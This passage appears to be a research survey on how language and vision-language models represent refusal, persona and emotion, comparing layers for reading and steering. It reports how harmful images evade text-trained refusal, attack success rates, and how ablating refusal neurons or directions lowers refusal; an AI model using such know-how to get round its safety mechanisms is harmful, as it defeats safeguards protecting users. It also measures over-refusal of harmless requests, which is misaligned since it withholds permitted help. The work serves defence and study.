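| Refusal direction, affine steering | 14 (0.44) | 19 (0.68) |

All four measurements are deeper in Qwen, so part of the difference in depth probably comes from the model rather than the concept. Persona is deeper than refusal with ordinary steering, but the gap almost disappears with affine steering. These studies therefore don't establish whether a model represents persona or refusal first.

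The refusal and persona directions are clearly different. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* compared them at layer 20 of a Llama and a Qwen model. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of −0.18 and −0.28 with a direction for a compliant persona, and −0.12 and −0.06 with an assistant axis. These values are small, though larger in magnitude than the 0.02 or so typical of random directions in spaces this large. They fit the steering results, in which moving a model towards the assistant produced more harmless answers but only slightly more refusals.

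Ghandeharioun and colleagues found much higher similarity between user-persona and refusal vectors, averaging 0.59 at layer 13 of Llama 2 13B. Some of that similarity may come from the format of the questions used to build the vectors. Those questions shared answer formats, and the same study showed that a shared "Yes" makes vectors much more alike.

Persona also seems to depend less on post-training than refusal does. The main directions along which roles vary were nearly the same in the base and instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B, whereas Reblitz-Richardson found little similarity between the refusal directions of the base and instruct versions of OLMo-3-7B. This comparison is only suggestive because the models and methods differ.

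The parts of a layer that matter may also differ between persona and refusal. Izawa and colleagues found that steering attention updates changed persona, while steering MLP updates barely did. Weng and colleagues found that MLP updates do most to raise the probability of refusal words, but they measured which words an update makes more likely, not the effect of steering it. Running both tests on both concepts in the same model would show whether attention matters more for persona.

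## Images: does visual harm reach the text safety representations?

A vision-language model is usually a language model with an image encoder attached. The encoder computes a vector for each patch of the image, and a small network called a projector maps these vectors into the space of the language model's token embeddings. The language model then processes them much as it processes words. In the widely copied LLaVA design, developers first train only the projector on captioned images, then train both it and the language model on questions about images. Little of this data concerns harm, so the finished model's safety comes mostly from earlier training on text.

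The safety that models show on text carries over poorly to images. In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) collected 20,531 images of subjects such as guns, injuries and pornography, and had a model write a caption for each. They then gave vision-language models either the caption or the image and asked them to describe the harmful content. The table shows how often the models avoided a toxic response when the subject was guns.

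| Model | Caption, original language model | Caption, vision-language model | Image, vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 52.5% | 51.9% | 2.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 39.5% | 39.3% | 0.8% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86.4% | 86.9% | 5.7% |

Training on images hardly changed how these models handled harmful text, but they almost never refused the same content when it came as an image. Describing a photograph of a gun isn't clearly harmful, so some of these responses may be acceptable, but the difference between text and images still needs explaining. Image training sometimes weakens text safety more than it did here. In the freezing experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat, nearly 59% of text-only attacks succeeded after the model had learned to accept images.

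The gap has three main explanations. Harmful images may not trigger the layers that respond to harmful text. They may produce a safety signal in the middle layers that fades before the output. Or the model may process visual harm with different components from those it uses for text.

### Images that don't trigger the text safety layers

Xu and colleagues used the logit lens to find where refusal begins. They told each model to reply "Sorry" to toxic input, then calculated how much each layer changed the probability of every word x:

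log(Pⱼ(x) / Pⱼ₋₁(x))

Here Pⱼ is the logit-lens probability at layer j. By this definition, refusal begins at the first layer where a word such as "sorry" gains more probability than any other word. For harmful text, attention to the toxic words peaked around the same layers, and blocking that attention at those layers reduced refusals more than blocking it at other layers.

At these layers, the average activation over an image's tokens was not very similar to the average for a text with the same meaning. When Xu and colleagues added the text's average to each image token, the models refused more often, especially when they did so at the layers where refusal begins. The experiment shows that those layers can use information at image tokens. It is weaker evidence about why they normally don't, because the edit inserts a text representation of the harm, which the model already responds to.

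Better support comes from an experiment in which Xu and colleagues trained a model to match an image's activations to those of its caption at every layer, without teaching it to refuse harmful images. The model avoided toxic responses to 30.8% of the gun images, compared with 2.0% for LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same language model. Some of the gain came from a related text that the method retrieves and supplies with each image. The rate was still below the 52% for captions, so matching the activations closed only part of the gap.

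In *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) applied their test for safety layers to Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, whose language model has 40 layers. For text, the similarity curve for harmless pairs separated from the curve for mixed pairs (one harmless request, one harmful) around layer 9 (relative depth 0.23). The gap was widest near layer 20 (0.50) and then narrowed. When the harm was in the image, the curves showed no clear gap in these layers.

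The researchers then trained a "security tensor", an addition to the input that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. One version is a fixed pattern added to every processed image, and the other is a set of 100 or 300 extra vectors placed between the image and the text. The training set had 400 harmful images paired with refusals and 600 harmless examples paired with the model's original answers. Of the harmless examples, 400 had questions worded like those in the harmful set, so that wording alone couldn't separate them from the harmful ones. When training left out these 400 examples, both versions made Llama refuse more than 90% of the similarly worded harmless requests.

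| Model | Harmful image requests refused: no tensor | With image tensor | With text tensor | Harmless requests refused: no tensor, image tensor, text tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 24.8% | 84.2% | 81.9% | 0.3%, 7.8%, 0.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 19.0% | 64.5% | 65.6% | 0.5%, 5.8%, 1.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.7% | 49.5% | 52.0% | 0%, 6.3%, 1.5% |

The tensors also worked on kinds of harm absent from their training data, such as privacy violations. In Llama, adding a tensor changed the activations for harmful image requests more than those for harmless ones, and this difference grew over roughly layers 9–20. Li, Yao and colleagues conclude that the tensors activate the text safety layers.

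The matching depth makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. The training objective rewards changing the response to harmful requests and preserving other responses, so a difference has to appear at some depth. Disabling layers 9–20 with a tensor in place would show whether the tensor depends on them. The model may also still represent visual harm even though the gap is missing without a tensor. As in text-only models, similarity at the last token may reflect a coming refusal more than harm, and Llama refused only a quarter of these requests.

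### A signal that rises and then fades

In *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the signal does appear for image inputs. The method compares the logit-lens scores at each layer with a list of words associated with refusal:

Fₗ = cos(W · hₗ, r)

Here W is the unembedding, hₗ is the activation at the last token, and r has a 1 for each listed word and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues subtracted the average for six safe prompts from the average for six unsafe ones. Four prompts of each kind included images. The difference rose in the middle layers and fell towards the end of the network.

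They then selected the range of layers where the difference was greater than at the final layer. In LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B (32 layers), this range was 16–29, or 0.50–0.91 of depth, so the signal lasted well beyond the middle. When they multiplied the weights of these layers by 1.1, the model refused 47 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests, up from 33, so the layers affect refusal as well as carrying a readable signal.

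Jiang and colleagues suggest that later layers dilute the signal as the model forms a relevant answer, but no experiment tests this. Another possible explanation is that the word list contains "criminal", "deadly" and "illegal" as well as "sorry". Middle layers might give more weight to words about harm, and later layers might replace them with words that open a reply. That would resemble the sequence that Zhou and colleagues described for text, and it wouldn't mean that the model had lost the information that leads it to refuse.

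The depth of the peak also varied with the type of prompt. Direct harmful requests gave a strong signal with or without a matching image. Jailbreaks gave a weaker signal that peaked later, and later still when they included a generated image. Attack success was higher when the peak came later. Jiang and colleagues argue that combining the image with the text delays the safety response and so makes the attack easier. The correlation doesn't establish this, because a jailbreak could weaken refusal in some other way and shift the peak as a side effect.

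To detect harmful inputs, the method sums the signal over the selected layers. The table gives AUROCs for text jailbreaks, for images that contain written harmful instructions, and for MM-SafetyBench, a set of requests whose images contain generated scenes, writing or both.

| Layers used | Text jailbreaks | Instructions written in images | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected layers | 0.925 | 0.830 | 0.977 |
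| All layers | 0.861 | 0.640 | 0.960 |
| All except the selected layers | 0.630 | 0.502 | 0.750 |

Choosing the layers clearly helps, most of all for instructions written in images. The absolute scores are probably too high, because the harmless examples were general questions about pictures, so they differed from the attacks in format as well as in harm. On XSTest, where harmless text requests resemble harmful ones, the score for LLaVA was 0.868.

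### Text neurons and visual neurons

Many of the images in these tests contain writing, so a model that seems to respond to visual harm may be responding to the words. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested the two separately in 10 vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They showed each model either a harmful scene or an image of a written harmful request, and in both cases asked it to list the steps of the activity shown. All 10 models refused the written requests more often than the scenes. The refusal rates for written requests and scenes were 89.2% and 57.8% for InternVL3.5-8B, and 61.7% and 10.4% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Scenes are more ambiguous than written requests, which may explain some of the difference.

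The researchers then looked for the neurons responsible for refusal. They counted each entry of an attention output or an MLP activation as a neuron, and searched in three steps:

1. Linear probes picked out neurons whose activations differed between harmful inputs the model refused and harmless inputs it answered.
2. The researchers set each candidate to its average value on harmless inputs. They kept it if this lowered the probability of refusal words significantly more than the same edit to randomly chosen neurons.
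3. They disabled the neurons found so far and repeated the search twice, because other neurons can take over when the main ones stop working.

For text, the search found 48 to 130 neurons per model, about 0.01% of the total. In the five models whose layer profiles the paper plots, they were concentrated in the MLPs of the middle layers. Disabling these neurons lowered refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points on requests similar to those used in the search, and by 2 to 21 points on a different dataset.

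For images, the search covered one more component but found only 0 to 9 neurons per model. In the eight models that had any, disabling them lowered refusal of similar images by 3 to 40 points. On new images, refusal changed by at most 6.3 points and sometimes rose. The visual neurons may therefore respond to features of the harmful images used in the search rather than to harm in general. Over 80% of those images came from one dataset.

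Disabling the text neurons also affected images, which suggests that images don't rely on a separate safety mechanism that is spread too widely to find. When harmful scenes came with the neutral question, disabling the text neurons lowered refusal by 9 to 33 points in nine of the ten models. The tenth, GLM-4.1V, refused only 10% of these scenes to begin with. Disabling the visual neurons changed refusal by −6.9 to +24.0 points.

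When a model refuses a harmful scene, it often relies on neurons that researchers can find using text alone. This suggests that visual harm reaches the text safety mechanism, though probably less reliably than harmful text does. The overlap between images and text could still lie mainly in how the model produces a refusal rather than in how it recognises harm. In some models, the text neurons affected the wording of refusals more than the decision to refuse. When they were disabled in Qwen3.5-9B, the drop in actual refusals on one test set was only 9% as large as the drop in stock refusal phrases.

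### Five directions against fifty

Li, Zhang and colleagues also counted the directions needed to capture text safety and image safety. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28 layers), they used the best layer for each, which was layer 12 (relative depth 0.43) for text and layer 20 (0.71) for images. At each of these two layers, they found the directions that best separated harmful from harmless inputs, then removed increasing numbers of them. The table shows the resulting change in refusal rate, in percentage points.

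| Directions removed | Text | Random directions, text | Images | Random directions, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

The paper concludes that about 5 directions capture text safety, whereas visual safety needs at least 50. This is much less convincing after subtracting the effect of removing random directions. Removing 1 visual direction then lowers refusal by 25 points, and removing 50 lowers it by 28. Most of the apparent gain from removing more directions therefore comes from removing more of the activation, whatever the directions represent.

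The text result is also weak. Removing five directions lowers refusal by only 4 points more than removing random ones, which is too small a difference to show how many directions text refusal needs. In three Qwen3-VL models, removing 50 visual directions instead of 5 lowered refusal by a further 9 to 35 points, but the paper gives no random comparison for these results. Visual safety may well involve many directions, but this experiment doesn't establish how many.

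### Transferring directions from text to images

If images activate the refusal mechanism too weakly, a direction computed from harmful text might strengthen the signal. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, using requests that are dangerous only when combined with a picture. In one, a user asks how to swap the components of "this mechanical item" alongside a picture of a pistol.

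The first analysis covered 200 such requests that Qwen3-VL-8B had failed to refuse. In 37% of them, the model ignored the dangerous part of the picture. In the other 63%, it responded to that part but didn't treat it as a risk. Most failures therefore happened after the model had recognised the relevant object, so a better image encoder alone wouldn't fix them.

At each layer, Xiao and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction by subtracting the mean activation for risky image requests the model answered from the mean for harmful text requests it refused. They added this direction at all token positions and measured refusal with the log-odds score that Arditi and colleagues used. Many of the directions raised refusal of risky image requests. The largest increases came in what the paper calls the refusal layers, which were layers 19–30 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B (relative depth 0.53–0.83)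 and 20–48 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B (0.42–1.00).

This agreement is less informative than it looks because Xiao and colleagues had defined the refusal layers as those where adding a similar direction makes the model refuse harmless questions. They had therefore already selected layers where steering works strongly. The new directions also made the models refuse more harmless image questions. For a usable defence, the important measure is the increase in refusals of risky requests minus the increase in refusals of harmless ones. This difference was especially large at layer 16 in Qwen (0.44) and layer 15 in Gemma (0.31), shortly before the refusal layers.

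Xiao and colleagues interpret the directions from these earlier layers as awareness of risk rather than a command to refuse. As evidence, they report that adding one made later layers attend more to the dangerous parts of the picture. Their method, safety-awareness representation transfer (SRT), starts from the most selective direction and trains it to disturb harmless inputs less while keeping its effect on risky ones. Of the benchmarks in the table, SIUO combines text and images that are harmless separately but unsafe together, VLSBench pairs harmless text with unsafe images, and MME measures general ability.

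| Measure | Qwen3-VL-8B, before → after | Gemma-3-12B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, SIUO | 46.7% → 19.8% | 68.9% → 23.4% |
| Unsafe responses, VLSBench | 34.1% → 1.5% | 69.4% → 3.0% |
| Responses both safe and helpful, SIUO | 38.2% → 69.9% | 33.7% → 61.0% |
| MME score | 2390 → 2389 | 2111 → 2084 |

The rise in responses that were both safe and helpful shows that the method did more than make the models refuse everything. The VLSBench figures might be too favourable because SRT used 300 of that benchmark's examples for training, but training on SIUO instead gave similar results of 3.2% and 2.7%. In Gemma, refinement gave up some safety to preserve ability. With the unrefined direction, only 11.4% of SIUO responses were unsafe, but the MME score fell to 2002.

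### Which layers to edit

Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, compared depths more directly by blocking groups of layers and measuring how often attacks succeeded. Attack success rose most when they blocked layers 12–14 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B (relative depth 0.43–0.50) and around layers 16–18 in LLaVA-OneVision. In LLaVA-OneVision, harmful and harmless inputs were also furthest apart at layer 17, and bypassing the MLPs in layers 16–18 increased attack success more than replacing attention in those layers with a uniform average. This fits with text safety neurons being concentrated in MLPs.

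Their defence, CARE, edits the MLP outputs by removing directions along which activations vary much more for attacks than for harmless inputs. It computes one set of directions from image tokens and another from text tokens, which makes it possible to test whether the two sets matter for different attacks. The table gives attack success in Qwen2.5-VL on two benchmarks and on images with small pixel changes optimised to produce toxic output.

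| Directions removed | JailBreakV | MM-SafetyBench | Altered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 36.3% | 61.1% |
| Random | 22.3% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| From text tokens only | 10.7% | 26.7% | 46.1% |
| From image tokens only | 14.3% | 17.5% | 15.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 8.7% | 4.6% |

Text directions helped more on JailBreakV, where much of the attack is in the wording, and image directions helped more on the other two. This supports the view that models process text and images partly separately, whereas the neuron study found substantial overlap. Both results can hold because Fu and colleagues removed directions that carry the attack, while Li, Zhang and colleagues disabled neurons that carry the refusal. A model could represent harmful text and harmful images differently and still refuse both through some of the same neurons.

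Fu and colleagues also applied the defence at different depths and averaged the attack success within each range of layers.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% (layers 1–12) | 21.7% (layers 16–24) | 23.8% (layers 25–35) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.1% (layers 1–9) | 11.5% (layers 10–18) | 13.8% (layers 19–26) |

The middle layers were best in both models. In LLaVA-OneVision, they led the early layers by 5.1 points and the late layers by 2.1. In Qwen2.5-VL, they led the early layers by only 0.6 points, which is too small to justify choosing one range over the other without an estimate of the uncertainty.

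### Differences between architectures

The layers and directions that work in one vision-language model may not suit another. Adding an image can raise or lower refusal. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' tests, a harmful image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal of openly harmful text requests from 90.7% to 76.9%, while a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-2B's from 85.6% to 95.6%. The imbalance between text and visual neurons was more consistent, appearing both in models that had an image encoder added later and in models whose developers describe them as multimodal from the start.

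Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, asked three models harmless questions about images, with and without an instruction to abstain if the answer was uncertain or not clearly visible. The models often abstained on questions they had answered without the instruction. When the models abstained, corrupting the image affected the score of the first output token, so they were still using the image. The refusal direction was much clearer in some architectures than in others.

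At each layer, Gupta and Chakraborty computed the difference-of-means direction from answers to abstentions. Projections onto this direction separated the two groups clearly in Qwen3-VL-8B and moderately in LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, but largely overlapped in Phi-3-Vision. Suppressing refusal-related activations still restored answers across the models, so a direction can be useful for steering a model even where it would make a poor monitor. These abstentions concerned uncertainty rather than harm, and the three models might compare differently on harmful images.

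## Is the best layer for reading also the best for steering?

In two studies from 2026, the reading layer, where a trained probe reads a concept best, was often a poor place to steer. Using the same layer for both would save time, because training a probe at every layer is quick, whereas finding the steering layer, where adding the concept changes behaviour most, means generating and scoring thousands of replies. The studies disagree about where steering works. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) found that steering emotion worked best between about the middle of the network and three-quarters of the way through. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found that steering factual answers did almost nothing in the middle and worked near the end.

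### Emotion in three multimodal models

Wang and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (28 layers), Phi-4-Multimodal (32) and MiniCPM-o-4.5 (36), which all accept text, sound and images. They chose emotion because all three formats can express it. Their 375 examples covered anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness, with 25 for each emotion in each format.

To read emotion, they averaged each layer's activations over all tokens and trained linear probes. In Qwen, the reading score measured transfer between formats: a probe trained on speech or images had to classify the emotion of a text. To steer, they took the difference of means between emotional and neutral examples at each layer, removed the two directions along which the examples varied most, and scaled the result to length 1. They then added this direction v as

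h → h + α‖h‖v

with α = 0.12, so the push was 12% of the activation's length at every layer. A separate classifier rated the emotion of the replies, which were up to 80 tokens long. The table shows how much steering Qwen towards joy raised the classifier's average probability of joy over 30 prompts.

| Layers steered | Increase in joy | 95% interval | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.098 |
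| 10, 14, 18 and 22, with a simpler "centroid" direction | +0.573 | +0.437 to +0.707 | −0.098 |
| 18 only | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 only (the reading layer) | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.019 |

The paper's headline result is a 26-fold gap between steering at the right layers and steering at the reading layer, but this compares four layers (0.549) with one (0.021). Comparing single layers gives a gap of about sevenfold, and the interval for layer 18 just includes zero. Neither ratio means much, because both divide by 0.021, which is indistinguishable from zero.

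Absolute differences are more informative. Moving the edit from layer 27 to layer 18 added 0.13, and steering four layers instead of one added another 0.40. Three-quarters of the total gain therefore came with the extra layers, although Wang and colleagues conclude that layer position matters more than the number of layers. Using four layers also applies roughly four times as much total steering, and the table has no condition with four late layers or with one layer steered more strongly.

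Other work also suggests that steering several layers works better than steering one. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering happiness at one layer shifted the activations there, but the shift disappeared within a few layers. Steering a range of layers made the shift last to the output. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the causal effect was spread over neighbouring layers, and steered a block of five.

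Wang and colleagues' best evidence about position comes from steering each of Qwen's 28 layers separately, with 100 replies per setting. The effect was near zero in layers 0–5 and 25–27. It peaked at layer 18 for joy (+0.194), layer 17 for anger (+0.079) and layer 20 for sadness (+0.040). They also tried 12 pairs of layers, and the strongest pairs came from layers 14, 18 and 22. So the last few layers seem to be a poor place to steer joy in this model, even though the sevenfold figure is shaky. The evidence for the other emotions is weaker. When GPT-5.5 judged replies to 150 prompts after four-layer steering, joy rose by 0.246, but sadness and anger rose by only about 0.02 each.

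The next table compares the three models. Wang and colleagues number the layers from 0 and divide each layer's number by that of the last layer, which makes their depths up to 0.04 higher than dividing by the total number of layers would.

| Model | Reading layer | Steering layer | Correlation between reading and steering across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
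| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

The steering layers fall between 48% and 74% of depth, while the reading layers range from 29% to 100%. Wang and colleagues call the steering band an "architectural invariant", but three models are too few to establish one, since three layers picked at random would fall within a band this narrow about one time in six. MiniCPM also adds little support. Steering its layers 14, 18, 22 and 27 together raised joy by only 0.022, with an interval that includes zero, so its peak at layer 19 could be noise.

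Reading and steering are also less separate than the peaks suggest. Before the comparison, the researchers decided to count the two as separate if their correlation across layers was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. In all three models, the peaks were at least five layers apart but the correlation was not below 0.30, so layers that were better for reading emotion also tended, to a moderate degree, to be better for steering it. In Qwen, the probe had already reached 95% of its best accuracy by layer 20, the steering layer. Choosing the first layer with near-maximum accuracy would have worked well, whereas choosing the most accurate layer led to layer 27.

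Wang and colleagues tried to turn this partial relationship into a prediction:

steering effect ∝ max(0, probe accuracy − θ) × max(0, layers remaining − τ)

The formula's two thresholds, θ and τ, were fitted separately for each model. The formula predicted the correct layer for the steering peak in Qwen, but was off by one layer in Phi-4 and nine in MiniCPM. Fitting two numbers to predict one peak is a lenient test, so the exact match in Qwen is only weak evidence for the formula.

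### Factual answers and the next word

Billa tried to predict where steering would work without running it. He used prompts with a correct one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of". His main measure is logit-lens accuracy:

A(l) = share of prompts for which the logit lens at layer l ranks the correct token first

Unlike a probe, this measure needs no training. Billa combines it with two other measures in his Linear Accessibility Profile. One is the gain in accuracy when a small trained network corrects the activation before the lens reads it. The other is how strongly a small random push at that layer changes the output.

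To steer, he chose a target answer, such as "Spanish", and took the difference in mean activations between prompts with that answer and prompts with other answers. He added this difference to the activations on the other prompts and measured how much the probability of the target rose. He did this for 24 pairs of answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", in five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A concept's highest lens accuracy at any layer predicted its largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, "Europe" and "Asia" had a peak accuracy of 0.41 and an effect of +0.20, compared with 0.006 and +0.004 for "heavy" and "light".

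Part of this correlation comes from concepts for which both numbers are close to zero. Among concepts with a peak accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was 0.84–0.93 in Llama and the two Qwen models but only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B.

Billa tested depth on five broader tasks in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. Lens accuracy was zero through layer 15 on every task and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering followed the same pattern. At layer 13, halfway through the model, it raised the target's probability by at most 0.006 on any task. Steering prompts about London towards "Paris" at layer 13 left the text unchanged, but at layer 22 (relative depth 0.85), the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct (16 layers), the edit also had no effect at the middle layer, 8, but worked at layer 13.

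The table shows how much the target's probability increased in Gemma-2-2B under four ways of choosing the layer. Billa excluded the final layer from the lens-based choice because the lens behaves anomalously there, and left out the probe for tasks with fewer than ten target prompts.

| Task | Best layer found by testing all | Highest lens accuracy | Always the second-to-last layer | Most accurate trained probe |
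|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a sequence | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Changing a word's form or meaning | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Choosing the steering layer by lens accuracy worked almost perfectly, but always steering the second-to-last layer did nearly as well, so depth explains much of the success. Across all layers and tasks, lens accuracy and steering effect had a rank correlation of 0.78, and a partial correlation of 0.51 once Billa controlled for layer number. The lens therefore seems to add information beyond depth. However, the control assumes a steady change from layer to layer, while both measures stay flat for most of the network and then jump, so some effect of depth may remain in the 0.51.

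The trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, so using its accuracy to choose a layer was close to arbitrary. That accuracy may also be weak evidence that the probe could read the model's representations. If it was trained to pick out the target prompts, as Billa's description suggests, always answering "other" would have scored between 88% and 99%, depending on the task.

Billa uses the lens and the small trained network to sort layers and concepts into three regimes:

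1. Neither finds the answer. The model hasn't represented it yet, so no steering method can work.
2. The network finds the answer but the lens doesn't. The information is present but not in a form that the output step can use. Difference-of-means steering fails, although another method might succeed.
3. The lens finds the answer, and difference-of-means steering works.

Sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," show the second regime. The network recovered the next item over 90% of the time by layer 5, while the lens recovered none until layer 18. Geography and arithmetic had also reached this regime by the middle layer, but the word and analogy tasks were still in the first, because the network didn't recover half of their answers until layers 19 and 20.

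Billa describes information in the second regime as nonlinearly encoded, but it may be linear and point away from the output words. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) applied his framework to medical exam questions. Across layers 5–25, a linear probe read a signal related to the model's failures more accurately than the logit lens, by 0.23. Steering three or five layers around the middle changed exam accuracy by +0.2 and −1.6 percentage points, neither distinguishable from zero.

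### Probe accuracy is nearly flat over most of the network

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, November 2026) suggests that reading often has no clear best layer, though any comparison between the reading layer and the steering layer assumes that reading and steering each have one. Sadeghi and Becker measured both at ten depths in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B (32 layers each) and Gemma-3-12B-it (48 layers). Their probes read whether an answer was true, whether a review was positive, and whether the model was unable to answer a trivia question. From three-eighths of the depth upward, no probe's AUROC varied by more than 0.04.

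The table compares the truth probe with two steering effects. The truth effect is how much steering with the difference of means raised the likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. The sentiment effect is how much steering raised the likelihood of positive words relative to negative ones as the next word after "Overall, the experience was". Both effects are on logarithmic scales, and each cell lists Llama, Qwen and Gemma in that order.

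| Relative depth | Truth probe, AUROC | Truth steering | Sentiment steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.93, 0.92, 0.89 | 0.31, 0.20, 0.13 | 0.23, 0.23, 0.09 |
| 0.31 | 0.95, 0.93, 0.93 | 0.46, 0.27, 0.25 | 0.30, 0.36, 0.25 |
| 0.38 | 0.96, 0.94, 0.95 | 0.43, 0.31, 0.37 | 0.46, 0.46, 0.52 |
| 0.44 | 0.96, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.33, 0.60, 0.56 | 0.85, 0.59, 0.73 |
| 0.50 | 0.96, 0.97, 0.97 | 0.19, 0.56, 0.38 | 1.11, 0.67, 0.97 |
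| 0.63 | 0.95, 0.96, 0.96 | 0.07, 0.12, 0.05 | 1.10, 1.04, 0.77 |
| 0.75 | 0.94, 0.96, 0.95 | 0.04, 0.10, 0.03 | 0.97, 1.27, 0.63 |
| 0.88 | 0.94, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.01, 0.14, 0.03 | 1.14, 1.36, 0.56 |

Between depths 0.38 and 0.88 in Llama, the truth probe lost only 0.02 AUROC, while truth steering lost nearly all its effect. The layer at depth 0.44, which Sadeghi and Becker had chosen in advance, scored within 0.006 of the best reading layer for every model and concept, and the confidence intervals overlapped. A new set of test questions could therefore move the best reading layer by several positions. Probe accuracy doesn't level off this early for every concept, since Poulis and colleagues' probes for the truth of arithmetic statements improved until late in the network.

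AUROC also flattens as it approaches its maximum of 1. An alternative is the discriminability index d′, which divides the distance between two groups' averages along a direction by their typical spread. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, a d′ of 3 gives an AUROC of 0.983, and doubling d′ raises AUROC by less than 0.02.

In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used d′ to choose the steering layer and got much better results than Billa did with probe accuracy. They steered five behaviours, including sycophancy and a preference for short-term rewards, in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. When the model answered with one letter, steering at the layer with the highest d′ gave a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer. For free-form replies, the figure was 89% when they computed the direction from the average over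 all reply tokens, but only 33% when they used the last token. They searched only layers 10–31 and didn't compare d′ with a fixed middle layer, so some of this success may come from excluding poor layers beforehand.

Hundia and colleagues measured separation along the same direction they steered with, whereas a trained probe can find a different one. Sadeghi and Becker compared a continuous range of directions between the two:

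w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the concept, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives less weight to directions in which the examples vary a lot, which helps a probe. A very large λ leaves the difference of means.

The best steering directions were closer to the difference of means than the best probes were in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. At depth 0.44, a direction close to the best truth probe steered only 21–64% as strongly as the difference of means, with side effects on unrelated text held equal. In Gemma, the difference of means barely separated true from false answers (AUROC 0.60) but still steered well. The best directions for reading and steering can therefore differ within a single layer, which extends earlier results from Marks and Tegmark and from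 Li, Patel and colleagues. If steering is weak at the best layer for reading, the probe may have found the wrong direction for steering, even if the layer is suitable.

How well a layer's probe accuracy predicts its steering benefit also depends on the model and the concept. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) tested speech models and found almost no correlation between the two across layers for speakers' gender in Whisper (0.004). For speakers' age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the layer with the highest probe accuracy was next to the layer with the largest steering benefit.

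### One word or a whole reply?

Wang and colleagues scored whole replies, while Billa mainly measured the probability of the next token. Their results may be compatible if a single output word is easiest to change late, once the direction lines up with the output step, and a disposition that shows throughout a reply is easiest to change earlier, while later layers can still act on it. Neither study tests this directly. They also used different models and steered them differently. Billa added the raw difference of means, whose length can vary between layers, so a weaker push could explain part of the failure at his middle layer.

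Sadeghi and Becker's results come closer to a test because they cover both kinds of outcome in the same models. Truth steering, scored on complete answers, peaked at depths 0.31–0.44 and had largely faded by 0.63. Sentiment steering, scored on the next word, was strongest at the deepest layer tested in Llama and Qwen. Gemma fits this pattern less well because its sentiment effect peaked at half depth and then fell by about two-fifths.

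The allowed side effect also differed between layers. For truth in Llama, it was about 15 times larger at layer 28 than at layer 4. Truth steering declined in the late layers despite this larger allowance, which makes the decline more convincing. If the allowance grew similarly for sentiment, the late sentiment effects are overstated. Truth and sentiment are also different concepts, and the contrast may come from that difference rather than from output length.

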